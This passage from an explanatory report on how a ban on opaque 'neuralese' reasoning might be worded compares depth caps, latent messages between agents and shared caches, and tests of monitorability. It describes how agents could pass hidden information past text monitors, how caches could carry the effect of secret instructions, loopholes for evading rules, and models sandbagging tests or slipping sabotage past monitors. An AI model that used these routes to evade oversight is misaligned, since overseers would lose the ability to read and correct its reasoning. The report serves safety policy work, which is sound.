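| Nothing | 0 | 24 |
| A nonlinear memory inside each layer | 2 | 280 |
| The last six layers (TTT-E2E) | 12 | 1,560 |
| All layers (dynamic evaluation) | 48 | 6,168 |
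| Nothing, but every token is a continuous thought | – | 3,145,728 |

The interval between updates matters as much as the update method. For word-level text, Krause and colleagues updated their models every five words. At that rate, dynamic evaluation over the same number of tokens would run through about 1.3 million layers in a row, close to the figure for continuous thoughts.

### Why Redwood counts the updates

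Redwood Research counts weight changes within a single use of a model toward its NLS depth, because the changed weights carry a state that nobody can read. If a model could store its last layer's activations where the first layer could read them at the next token, it could carry on hidden reasoning indefinitely. Redwood argues that, in principle, suitable weights could make the weight changes carry this information, and that it is hard to rule out in advance that a given method will do this.

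Redwood is less sure about dynamic evaluation. If, during training, a model using it only reads text written by others, Redwood says the depth does not rise. If the model also updates its weights while answering or during reinforcement learning, the depth becomes very high under the current definition, but Redwood says it might be reasonable to change that definition. The updates come from an ordinary training rule for predicting text, and no one has trained the model to exploit them, so it might never learn to use them for reasoning.

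TTT-E2E lacks that safeguard. Its developers train the starting weights so that the model performs well after updating itself, which requires running gradients back through the updates. If storing different information at token 1,000 would improve a prediction at token 5,000, training changes the model to store it. Redwood says that this explicitly optimizes the model to record hidden thoughts in a form that is useful later, and would count such methods as deep even if it exempted dynamic evaluation. Redwood has looked at several similar proposals and found the same problem in each.

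An experiment by Tandon and colleagues supports the distinction. They removed attention from a small transformer, so it could remember earlier tokens only through weight updates. Without training through these updates, the model predicted text only slightly better than one with no memory. Training through the updates made them carry far more useful information, and the model then did almost as well as one with full attention.

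At the same interval, dynamic evaluation has about four times as many layers in a row as TTT-E2E, so a cap on depth would be stricter with dynamic evaluation, even though it worries Redwood less. A drafter who shares Redwood's view would have to add a separate rule about training through updates.

TTT-E2E, as tested, is a long way from hidden reasoning. With 3 billion parameters, it predicted long texts better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. But it found a pass key hidden in a text of that length 6 percent of the time, against 99 percent for full attention. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) points out that its advantage in prediction existed before the first update and stayed about the same over the first 8,000 tokens. The updates seem to store a rough impression of the text. Redwood considers such methods much less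 dangerous than full feedback unless the updates are very frequent, and it worries about what they might learn if a company scaled them up.

### Training between uses

Training sets every language model's weights by sending corrections from late layers to early ones. If this counted toward a model's depth, a training run with a million updates would give even Gemma 3 1B a depth in the billions. That figure would not measure what the model can think through while it works on a problem.

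Redwood Research therefore excludes training that happens between uses, including further training after release. It treats this training as something the company does to the model, outside the system whose reasoning it wants to measure. It also excludes cases where an AI system helps change its own weights or another model's, as long as readable text comes in between, such as code the system writes for the next training run. It would make an exception if a company ran many updates within each answer to pass information between forward passes.

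The distinction is hard to maintain for assistants that learn continuously. One company might train its assistant every night on the day's conversations, while another might have its assistant store activations every night and read them in the morning. Both methods would carry unreadable information from one day to the next at the same pace. Redwood counts only the second, because in that case the model itself stores and fetches the information as part of its work.

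### Should slow loops be exempt?

Redwood also sets out an alternative definition that would treat the two assistants alike. It would ignore any loop through an unreadable state that runs extremely slowly, perhaps one step per day or week. The argument for this is that fast loops are more dangerous. A plan that needed 1,000 hidden steps would take nearly three years at one step a day, but a model with continuous thoughts could complete them while answering one question. The exemption would also let developers build personal assistants with efficient long-term memories, which would otherwise count as having the same unlimited depth as the worst designs.

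Redwood keeps slow loops in its main definition because it finds it "scary" to train a model to store and fetch information that people can't understand. Speed is also a poor measure of what a memory can hold. An assistant may reason for hours in readable text between writes to memory, and a single unreadable entry could carry the conclusion into every later conversation. Someone monitoring only those conversations would see the model act on a plan that doesn't appear in them.

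An exemption would need to limit the number of steps inside each loop as well as the number of loops. Researchers have begun to test "sleep" phases, in which a model processes text it has already read before it has to answer. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) tests this offline recurrence on problems that need long serial computation, including Rule 110, a simple rule for repeatedly updating a row of 0s and 1s, with no known general shortcut to the result. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, longer sleep improved results, so developers have a reason to extend it. An assistant that slept once a night would satisfy a limit of one loop per day, but if each sleep had 1,000 steps, it could take 365,000 hidden steps in a year.

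## Agents that exchange embeddings or caches instead of text

An unreadable memory carries a model's hidden results into its own later work, and a developer can also send them to another model. Developers often divide a task among several agents, each a language model with its own role, such as planner, critic or programmer. The agents normally exchange text, which is slow because the sender has to produce its message token by token and the receiver then has to process it. In latent communication, the sender passes on some of its internal numbers instead.

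### What agents can send

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the first layer. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023), models debate questions by exchanging averages of embeddings. The method, CIPHER, weights each candidate token's embedding by its probability, as Soft Thinking does within a single model. If a model gives 60 percent to "9" and 40 percent to "6", it sends 0.6 times the embedding of "9" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "6", so the other model receives information about both tokens.

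Two copies of LLaMA2-70B that debated for three rounds solved 85.0 percent of a set of arithmetic problems when they exchanged CIPHER messages and 81.1 percent when they exchanged text. On grade-school math, the scores were 66.0 and 64.8 percent. People can translate a CIPHER message by looking up the real token nearest to each averaged embedding, but this discards the alternative tokens, which seem to produce the gain. CIPHER worked about as well when Pham and colleagues used averages only where the model was unsure of the next token, but accuracy dropped sharply when they used them only where it was confident.

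Hidden states contain more of the sender's work. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system in which the sender writes a plan and passes on its last layer's hidden state at every token. A small trained adapter rescales these states, which then enter the receiver's first layer in place of the plan's words. On simulated household tasks, a receiver based on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 70.5 percent of the time in familiar settings, compared with 67.1 percent for a model fine-tuned on the written plans. On competition math, the written plans did better, at 38.4 percent to 36.9 percent.

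Du and colleagues also trained a sender to compress its plan into as few as eight continuous thoughts. The success rate on household tasks fell to 66.4 percent, but the time to produce a message fell from 9.19 seconds to 0.39 seconds or less.

Agents can also share their KV caches. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which both agents run the same model. At every layer, the system joins the first agent's keys and values to those of the second agent's instructions and adjusts their positions. The second agent can then attend to everything the first has processed, as if it were in its own context.

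*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) made cache exchange work between different models. Both models process the question, and a small trained network at each layer translates the sender's cache entries and adds them to the receiver's. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered 52.6 percent of a set of science questions correctly, taking 0.30 seconds per question. When the models exchanged text instead, it scored 44.0 percent and took 0.81 seconds. With another copy of Qwen3-0.6B as the sender, cache exchange still reached 50.6 percent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowledge from the other model.

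### LatentMAS, and whether the receiver uses the message

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, which combines cache messages with continuous thoughts. Four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each agent takes up to 80 hidden steps and then passes its cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. The method needs no training, because a fixed matrix converts the hidden states into something close to ordinary embeddings.

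These results are for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy in percent and time in seconds per run:

| Test | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, LatentMAS | Tokens, text | Tokens, LatentMAS | Time, text | Time, LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 92.3 | 93.8 | 2,324 | 860 | 1,739 | 543 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 94.6 | 94.4 | 2,252 | 529 | 2,059 | 703 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 69.5 | 74.6 | 3,695 | 1,164 | 3,628 | 1,275 |
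| AIME 2024 (math) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 38,596 | 8,953 | 2,808 | 688 |

The savings in tokens and time are large on every test, but the gains in accuracy are mostly small. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the difference is a single problem. LatentMAS still used almost 9,000 written tokens on that test, about 70 percent as many as one agent working alone, so much of the reasoning probably stayed in text.

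Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the solver uses what the other agents send by swapping in the cache from a different question. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68 percent with either the right cache or the wrong one. On medical questions, the wrong cache lowered the score by 0.4 points, while a cache full of zeros lowered it by 14.7. The solver apparently benefited from having a normal-looking cache, whether or not it belonged to the question.

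The result was very different when the sender had information the receiver needed. The sender read a list that paired four made-up names with four made-up code words, and the receiver had to give the name paired with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly in three runs of 500 questions. With a cache that held no useful facts, it was right about a quarter of the time. With a cache from another question, about 64 percent of its answers followed that question's list.

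The same test detected no transfer of private facts through the released version of Cache-to-Cache, although Cheng and colleagues don't conclude that the method's benchmark gains are spurious. The test did detect a little transfer through KVComm, which shares about a third of the layers.

The benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence that agents already reason together in hidden states. The test with private facts matters more for oversight, because it shows that one agent can pass information to another without any text for a monitor to read.

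### Five agents and three rounds

Redwood Research treats a group of communicating agents as one system, so a hidden chain can run through several of them. Suppose that five agents each run Gemma 3 1B, whose forward pass has an NLS depth of 1,954, and exchange messages for three rounds. They may all send their messages at once in each round, or they may take turns, with each agent reading the message before its own. Ignoring small adapters, the depths are roughly:

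| What the agents send | Depth if all send at once | Depth if they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,954 | 1,954 |
| Caches, each layer to the same layer | 1,966 | 1,966 |
| Hidden states, one pass per message | 5,862 | 29,310 |
| 40 hidden states per message, each fed back into the sender | 234,480 | 1,172,400 |

When agents exchange text, each message ends the chain of hidden computation, so adding agents or rounds doesn't lengthen it. A hidden-state message goes from the sender's last layer to the receiver's first, which adds a whole forward pass to the chain. If agents send 15 such messages over three rounds, the chain grows by three passes when everyone in a round sends at the same time, and by 15 when they take turns.

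The last row also includes the passes an agent makes while preparing its message. The compressed version of Interlat belongs in that row. CIPHER does too, because each averaged embedding becomes the sender's next input. The uncompressed version of Interlat belongs in the row above, because the sender writes its plan in ordinary tokens and the hidden states are a by-product.

Sharing caches adds almost no depth, because each layer of one agent reads entries from the same layer of another, as it reads its own cache. The receiver has more tokens to attend to, but five full contexts instead of one add only 12 levels. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 systems, sorts designs partly by which of the sender's layers connect to which of the receiver's, and this largely determines the depth. If layer 10 of each agent read entries from layer 20 of the other, every exchange would add about ten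 layers to the chain, as happens when loops share a cache.

The depth of LatentMAS comes entirely from its continuous thoughts. If three agents take 80 steps each before the solver starts, the hidden chain is 241 passes long, which is 8,676 layers for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Without those steps, the four agents together would have the depth of one forward pass.

### What a shared cache can hide

A shared cache can carry a lot of information even when the depth is low. Fu and colleagues had a model read worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the cache entries for the examples and kept only those for the question. The model answered 62.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 58.4 percent when it had read no examples and 63.4 percent when it kept all the entries. The entries for the question therefore retained about four fifths of the benefit of the examples.

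An inspector who saw the question next to its cache would not find the examples in the text. Similarly, the cache entries for a harmless paragraph could pass on the effect of secret instructions that the sender read just before it.

The cache also has plenty of room for such information. In a model with 36 layers and eight key-value heads per layer, where each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, every token adds 73,728 numbers to the cache. At 16 bits per number, the cache for 1,000 tokens takes up about 147 megabytes, while the text takes up a few kilobytes.

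Newer methods of latent communication send less data, but what they send is no easier to read. KITE, the method in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), transmits the cache of a single layer. In this example, one layer would still take up 4 megabytes, about a thousand times as much as the text. The method in *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sends only selected entries and largely preserves performance.

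Redwood Research acknowledges this gap in its own measure, warning that agents could communicate in concerning ways by sharing parts of a KV cache while their depth increases only slightly.

### The largest unreadable computation

Redwood Research therefore proposes a second measure. It defines an opaque system as one or more models that interact without going through natural-language-rooted tokens, and counts the arithmetic operations in the largest such system. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token. If every model in the table below is the size of Gemma 3 1B and processes 32,768 tokens, the rough figures are:

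| System | Depth | Operations in the largest opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 1,954 | 6.6 × 10¹³ |
| One model with continuous thoughts | 64 million | 6.6 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000 ordinary models that exchange text | 1,954 | 6.6 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000 ordinary models that share caches | 1,994 | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 models with continuous thoughts that exchange hidden states | At least 64 million | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ |

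Continuous thoughts arrange about the same amount of arithmetic in a much longer chain, so they increase the depth but not the number of operations. Connecting 1,000 models through their caches increases the number of operations without lengthening the chain. Models that exchange text can pass on only what they write, but if they share caches, they can pool a thousand times as much unwritten work as one model could do alone, for example by each examining a different part of a computer network for weaknesses.

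Depth also doesn't capture a change that particularly worries Redwood Research. Suppose a company already has 1,000 models with continuous thoughts that write to each other in text, and it lets them exchange hidden states instead. The depth may hardly change, but the largest opaque system becomes 1,000 times as big. Developing the deep models may take a lot of research, but connecting them afterward may be easy. Redwood would like developers to avoid deep models, but if that proves impossible, it still wants them to avoid connecting the models this way.

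The second measure would make a poor legal limit on its own. It grows in proportion to the computation each model does, so it rises much faster than depth as companies build larger ordinary models. A fixed cap would soon forbid a single large transformer with a readable chain of thought. Redwood Research intends the measure to detect the very large jumps when a developer connects many agents. A regulator could detect them by comparing the whole system with one of its agents. The ratio is 1 for agents that exchange text and 1,000 for the swarm with shared caches.

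### Where one system ends

Both measures depend on what counts as part of the system. Redwood Research includes all the agents that work together on a problem but leaves out human users and the computers that a model operates through tool calls. A program that a model runs may therefore perform billions of operations in a row without adding to the model's depth. Leaving out these operations makes sense for ordinary software, because an overseer can read both the program and its output.

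The exclusion becomes a loophole if a developer can call anything a tool. Excluding a second language model that receives a written request and returns a written answer is not a problem, because the text ends the hidden chain either way. But if the "tool" receives and returns hidden states, excluding it would hide the most important connection. The exclusion should therefore cover only tools that exchange readable data with the model.

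Whether copies count as one model or several depends on how a rule defines a model. If it defines a model by its weights, the four agents in LatentMAS are one model and the two in Cache-to-Cache are separate models, although both systems share caches. If it defines a model as one running instance, every agent is separate. Models can communicate this way even when they differ. In one of the experiments by Du and colleagues, a LLaMA model trained to read hidden states from a Qwen model did slightly better on household tasks than one that received them from a model in its own family.

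A rule must also allow ordinary cache reuse. When thousands of conversations start with the same instructions, a company can process those instructions once and give every conversation a copy of the cache. Liu distinguishes this reuse, which only avoids repeated computation, from messages meant to help agents collaborate. Intent is hard to verify, but an inspector can run the receiving model on the text in that model's log and compare the resulting cache with the one it received. An ordinary reused cache will match, apart from rounding, but a cache that contains continuous thoughts won't. Neither will the entries that remain after someone deletes the examples in front of a question.

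### Wording that reaches messages between models

A ban on recurrence inside a model doesn't clearly cover any of these messages. Suppose two ordinary transformers, A and B, exchange hidden states, with A's last layer feeding B's first layer and B's last layer feeding A's first. Neither model contains a loop, but the pair can run an unlimited chain of hidden reasoning. If A and B are identical copies that also share their caches, they can do the same computation as one model with continuous thoughts, so a developer could evade the ban by using two copies.

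A rule would have to apply to running instances and to everything that passes between them. One possible wording is:

> A running instance of a model may receive from another instance only either readable text or stored state that the receiving model would produce in one ordinary pass over the text in its own log.

This wording would permit text messages and ordinary cache reuse but forbid the messages in CIPHER, Interlat and LatentMAS. It would also forbid Cache-to-Cache, because the receiver could not have produced the other model's entries itself. Forbidding Cache-to-Cache is strict, given how little depth it adds, but a rule that allowed it would need another way to detect what the sender had read beforehand. The wording doesn't restrict loops or continuous thoughts inside a single agent, so the ban would also need a limit on depth.

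A weaker rule could let agents exchange unreadable messages if they attached a text summary. Liu recommends sending both, joined by a cryptographic link, where outsiders need to audit a system. Such a link can show that nobody altered the message in transit, but not that the summary is complete or accurate. On security, Liu similarly notes that a legitimate sender can still transmit harmful content.

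On present evidence, a text-only rule would mainly slow agents down, by about a factor of four for LatentMAS. The loss in accuracy could grow as companies train agents to communicate without text. Du and colleagues have already designed chains of three agents that developers can train as a single network, with corrections passed backward through the messages. In their test with a small model, the chain succeeded on 62.1 percent of household tasks in familiar settings, compared with 58.3 percent for the same arrangement using text. As with recurrent memory tokens, this training does nothing to keep the messages readable.

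## How different wordings of a ban sort these designs

A text-only rule for messages between agents leaves open what may happen inside each model. For that, drafters can choose among at least seven kinds of rule, several of which Redwood Research considers as alternatives or additions to its own measure:

1. No recurrent layers: no layer may compute its state at one token from its own state at the token before.
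2. Depth cap: no AI system may exceed a fixed opaque serial depth.
3. Language-rooted outputs only: whatever one forward pass hands to a later one must meet Redwood's conditions for natural-language-rooted output.
4. Bit limit: a forward pass may hand on only a few bits, about as many as a token holds.
5. No gradients: training may not send corrections back through anything that one forward pass hands to a later one.
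6. Ability cap: no model may solve problems above a set difficulty without writing out its reasoning.
7. Required score: a company may use a model only if monitors do well enough at overseeing it in standard tests.

Taken literally, Rules 3 to 5 would forbid every transformer, because later passes read the KV cache and training sends gradients through it. The verdicts below therefore exempt any state that a shallow circuit can rebuild from the text in the model's log. This exemption covers the KV cache, Mamba's summary and the delta rule's table.

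### Definitions written to settle bets

In his prediction market *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, Fabien Roger asks whether the first AI to speed up AI progress thirtyfold will reason mainly in text. An AI does so if it meets two conditions when it produces an answer. First, every path of more than 100,000 serial operations must pass through a format made mostly of words or pieces of words that make sense to at least some human readers. Second, the answer must take at least a million serial operations in total. A ban would need only the first condition, since the second is there to exclude AIs that hardly reason at all.

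Roger counts only "heavy" operations such as matrix multiplications, two for each attention block and two for each feed-forward block. One pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 of these operations. For comparison, he notes that if a neuron needs a millisecond to fire, a human brain can perform 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adopts this definition but lowers the limit to 10,000, because current reasoning models perform at most about 500 heavy operations per pass. Its example is Qwen3-235B, which performs 470, or five in each of its 94 layers. With continuous thoughts, a model of that depth could take 212 hidden steps under Roger's limit and 21 under the lower one. A single M2RNN layer multiplies its state by a matrix at every token, so over a text of 32,768 tokens it would perform 32,768 heavy operations, which is within Roger's limit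 but above the lower one.

Other markets define the term differently. *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* counts a model as using neuralese if its activations can pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming discrete, for example as tokens. Tokens still count as a bottleneck even if nobody can read them. Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* depends instead on whether humans can follow the model's thinking. A model that reasons in invented tokens would therefore count as using neuralese in the second market but not in the first. The same would be true of an ordinary transformer whose chain of thought had turned to gibberish, even though its depth had not changed.

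### The verdicts

The first table assumes a text of 32,768 tokens, a depth cap of 100,000 by Redwood's measure, and Roger's original limit. For designs that take hidden steps, it assumes 1,000 steps in a model the size of Gemma 3 1B, unless the row names another system. "Depends" in the gradient column means the answer depends on how the developer trains the model.

| Design | No recurrent layers | Depth cap | Language-rooted only | Bit limit | No gradients | Roger |
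|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Mamba | Ban | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Kimi-K3 (delta rule) | Ban | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Transformer with one M2RNN layer | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban | Allow |
| Two to four loops (Loopie, Ouro) | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
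| Loops that share a cache only during use | Allow | Ban | Ban | Ban | Allow | Ban |
| Continuous thoughts (Coconut) | Allow | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Allow | Ban | Ban | Ban | Depends | Ban |
| Invented tokens | Allow | Ban | Ban | Allow | Allow | Ban |
| Recurrent Memory Transformer, 64 segments | Allow | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban | Allow |
| Stored activations, 1,000 conversations | Allow | Ban | Ban | Ban | Depends | Allow |
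| TTT-E2E | Allow | Allow | Ban | Ban | Ban | Allow |
| LatentMAS, 240 hidden steps | Allow | Ban | Ban | Ban | Allow | Allow |
| Agents that share ordinary caches | Allow | Allow | Ban | Ban | Depends | Allow |
| Text diffusion that passes only tokens | Allow | Allow | Allow | Ban | Allow | Allow |
| DiffusionGemma | Allow | Disputed | Ban | Ban | Depends | Allow |

The ability cap and the required score have no columns, because a design alone doesn't determine how a trained model will perform. For every rule, the next table gives one design it wrongly bans and one it wrongly permits, judged by whether the design allows long hidden reasoning.

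| Rule | Wrongly catches | Wrongly lets through | Checkable before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recurrent layers | Mamba | Continuous thoughts | Yes |
| Depth cap | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if the cap is tight | Many agents pooling work through shared caches | Yes |
| Language-rooted only | Two agents that exchange a single hidden-state message | A transformer that loops 1,000 times before each token | Yes, with some judgment |
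| Bit limit | Fast robot controllers | Invented tokens | Yes |
| No gradients | Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer | LatentMAS | Yes, from the training plan |
| Ability cap | A large ordinary transformer that uses its layers well | A continuous-thought model that holds back in tests | No |
| Required score | An ordinary transformer that writes very little | A full-bandwidth transformer that still writes everything out | No |
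| Roger's limit | A delta-rule model reading more than 100,000 tokens one by one | 200 continuous thoughts in a 94-layer model | Yes, if the length of answers is known |

The rule against recurrent layers is the least accurate. It bans three designs, two of them harmless, and allows every design that sends results back from late layers to early ones. Defining "recurrent" to include such feedback would make the rule more accurate, but it would then need a separate test for how much feedback is too much.

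Roger's limit allows activations to accumulate across conversations because he counts only operations "during the generation of an answer". It is unclear how he would count a delta-rule layer, which normally multiplies its memory by a matrix at every token but could use a parallel scan. A forecaster can leave such cases to a judge, and Roger planned to settle his market using speculation about secret architectures, but a regulator would need better evidence.

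Redwood Research describes a further loophole in the bit limit. One forward pass could do the thinking for several thousand tokens and store the results in a cache, and later passes could read them out with almost no computation. Each pass would pass on only one token's worth of bits, yet the model would have avoided the bottleneck. Redwood suggests capping the total bits passed on at a fixed fraction of the arithmetic, and the computation for any one token at a fixed multiple of the average. Robots that must react quickly might break both limits for legitimate reasons.

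Redwood also doubts that a rule on gradients would be enough on its own. Developers might adopt ways of updating weights that nobody calls backpropagation, and it's unclear how much worse continuous thoughts would work without gradients, since LatentMAS already works without any training.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 12,200 levels of almost nothing

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how far trivial operations can distort a depth count. Each of its 61 layers twice runs the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which rescales the rows of a small table so that each adds up to 1, then does the same for the columns. Fixing the columns slightly upsets the rows, so the algorithm repeats both steps many times. Redwood Research counts 100 levels for each run:

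$$61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200$$

This is more than six times the depth of Gemma 3 1B. But each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't hold a plan or an argument. When Redwood ignores these runs, the longest path is 25 percent shorter. That is a smaller reduction than you would expect from removing 12,200 levels, presumably because other calculations in the layer run alongside the normalization and form the longest path once the normalization is ignored.

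DeepSeek-V4-Pro would pass a cap of 100,000. Under a tighter cap, its developer could ask for an exemption and would have to disclose only how much arithmetic the routine performs and how many learned parameters it uses. The developer could probably also meet the tighter cap, with little downside, by using less precise normalization or a different algorithm.

Redwood considers two more general fixes. The first is to use gates with 256-bit inputs, so that two inputs hold all 16 numbers and one gate performs the whole normalization. The model's weights would then have to be inputs to the circuit, because otherwise a single gate could also compute learned parts of the network that have few inputs and outputs. Larger tables would still need larger gates. The second is to weight each path by the amount of arithmetic along it, but nobody has worked out how. Roger's restriction to heavy operations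 is a crude version of this and would exclude the normalization.

An exemption based only on how little compute an operation uses would be too broad. An M2RNN update also uses little compute, since each head multiplies a table of 1,024 numbers by a matrix with 256 learned entries. But M2RNN carries the result to the next token, so small steps can build up into a long computation. A safer exemption would require few inputs, no learned parameters and no state carried from one token to the next.

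### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times or 1.1 times

The dispute over DiffusionGemma is about which points count as readable. This Google DeepMind model starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers called a self-conditioning vector. Like a CIPHER message, this vector is a weighted blend of token embeddings. The model adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts another.

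Engels, McDougall and colleagues, in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran the automatic depth calculator on the model and on its sister, Gemma 4 26B A4B, which writes one token at a time:

| Model | What counts as readable | Depth by calculator | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Written tokens | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Finished canvases only | 608,016 | 28.6 |
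| DiffusionGemma | The state after every step as well | 23,571 | 1.1 |

In normal use, the model stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the high figure falls to about a third or less. The calculator's error for mixture-of-experts models inflates all three depths, but it should largely cancel in the ratios because both models use the same kind of experts.

To find out whether the intermediate state is readable, Engels and colleagues limited each vector to either the eight most likely tokens or those with a probability above 3 percent. The model performed as well as before under either limit. In responses to 800 user prompts, more than 85 percent of the tokens above the 3 percent threshold matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one, even in the first steps. The top-eight version contained many unrelated tokens, especially in later steps, when the model is nearly certain of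 one token and the other seven are mostly noise. Noise could in principle carry a message, so only the threshold version is good evidence for the lower figure.

Redwood Research still classifies DiffusionGemma as deep, regardless of experimental results, because blends of tokens are not natural-language-rooted. A regulator who must decide before training has good reason to follow Redwood, because the factor of 1.1 was measured on one finished model. Engels and colleagues warn that different training, such as extensive reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much more opaque. A developer who wanted the lower figure before training could pass only tokens from one step to the next, as the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream do.

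Even a state made of readable tokens can be hard to follow. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs, it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the final answer omitted a digit the model had needed for its reasoning. Redwood suspects that text diffusion will generally be less legible than an ordinary chain of thought, and suggests that a stricter rule could limit how much text one pass may produce. A sentence would be fine, but 10,000 tokens would be concerning. However, a very tight limit might encourage a model to pack hidden meanings into the few tokens it has.

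### Testing what a model can do without writing

A regulator could measure hidden reasoning instead of inferring it from a model's design. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Gould, Ward and colleagues that Redwood discusses, estimates frontier models' time horizons without a chain of thought, meaning how long a person would take to do the tasks that models can do without written reasoning. Engels and colleagues cite it as evidence that these horizons are getting longer even among models that write one token at a time. By the UK AI Security Institute's estimates, a ten-minute cap on this horizon would have permitted GPT-5.6 Sol and forbidden Astra, whatever the reason for Astra's improvement.

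This is closer to what overseers care about than a count of additions. But if ordinary transformers keep improving, a fixed cap will eventually forbid them too. Redwood also doubts that testers can reliably draw out a model's full ability, which is a problem for the measurement by Gould and colleagues too. Training the model extensively on similar problems might teach it new skills, but with too little training it could underperform on purpose.

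A relative measure would reduce the problem of steady progress. In its proposal for companies, Redwood suggests comparing a design change's effect on a model's score without a chain of thought to its effect on the overall score. A change that made the model better at everything would follow the historical relationship between the two scores, so one that mainly helped hidden reasoning would show up as a departure from it.

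Tests of monitorability measure what an overseer can learn from the text a model writes. OpenAI has published a suite of such tests and found that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor. A ban that required a minimum score would therefore favor models that write more over equally shallow models that write less. DiffusionGemma scored about as well as Gemma 4 on these tests despite writing shorter chains of thought. This may be partly because its answers ran over many canvases, with only text passing between them. Engels and colleagues still suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways the text doesn't show.

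Redwood considered requiring the chain of thought to stay legible, but weakly believes this is a bad idea. Companies would have a reason to train models to produce clean-looking text, which could make it a less accurate record of the models' reasoning. A regulator could instead have another program rewrite the reasoning as the model works, removing anything without a clear meaning to people, and check whether the model still performs well. For instance, the program could replace an unexplained 20-digit number with a random one. If performance held up, the model probably wasn't relying on hidden codes. But a model that used a code only on rare, important occasions could still pass, and nobody can run this test before the model exists.

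### Commit to a design or to a test result?

The 2026 exchange *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* discusses whether a ban should judge designs or results. AI companies publish risk reports arguing that their models are safe to use, and these currently rely on the claim that models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without discussing it in their chains of thought. The opening post argues that if neuralese is bad because it weakens this claim, tests should be able to show it. Under its proposal, companies would agree to use a model internally only if it failed to get difficult sabotage past a monitor, even after a serious effort to draw out its abilities. The monitor could use whatever interpretability tools the company uses in practice.

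According to the post, supporters and critics of neuralese could both accept this rule because it favors no particular method of oversight. A company that failed the test could build a better monitor or undo the change that caused the failure. Unlike any architectural ban, the rule would also apply to ordinary transformers that became too good at unwritten reasoning.

The main reply is that the test comes too late. By the time anyone can run it, many people have worked hard on the model and the company badly wants to use it. Staff would argue, again for each model, over whether the testers had tried hard enough and whether a patched monitor was now sufficient. Undoing an architectural change means repeating an enormously expensive training run, so the respondent expects companies to settle for half measures such as a little extra fine-tuning. A chain of thought can also reveal problems that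 sabotage tests miss because nobody thought to test for them.

The original poster replies that it's easier to get a design dropped once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring. The respondent agrees that evidence helps but doubts it will arrive in time, because a new architecture might make no difference at first and only speed up later progress in hidden reasoning. Suppose hidden reasoning ability doubles with each generation of ordinary models and triples with each generation of the new design. If the two start equal, they would differ by a factor of 1.5 after one generation, which is easy to dismiss, and 3.4 after three, when the company may depend on the new design.

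Astra gives the respondent's argument some support. OpenAI measured a substantial drop in monitorability, could not fully explain it and released the model. This shows that bad test results don't stop a release by themselves. It doesn't show that the proposed commitment would fail, because OpenAI had not made it.

Two other participants disagree about whether an architectural rule is possible. One thinks "neuralese" is too vague for binding rules and so prefers tests. The other distinguishes chains of thought that drift away from readable language from architectures whose serial depth grows without bound. To this participant, the drift seems certain to be a problem. The participant puts the chance that the architectures become a problem at about 25 percent, but considers them potentially much more dangerous and notes that they have a precise mathematical definition. DiffusionGemma and DeepSeek-V4-Pro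 show that this definition still depends on what counts as readable and which operations count, though neither dispute affects a design like Coconut.

The respondent proposes combining the two commitments. With a limit on architecture, less would depend on the tests, and the tests would cover problems that don't come from architecture. The respondent also suggests that companies might publish their test results instead of promising to reach a certain score. They would then have less reason to game the tests, and researchers could include methods too unreliable to use for deciding whether a company may use a model.

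### Where a numerical cap could sit

No one knows how much serial depth a dangerous plan requires, so the only way to set a cap is to put it between the designs people want to allow and those they want to forbid. By Redwood's figures, closed models that reason in text probably have a serial depth of at most about 34,000, while 1,000 continuous thoughts give even a model as small as Gemma 3 1B a depth of almost 2 million.

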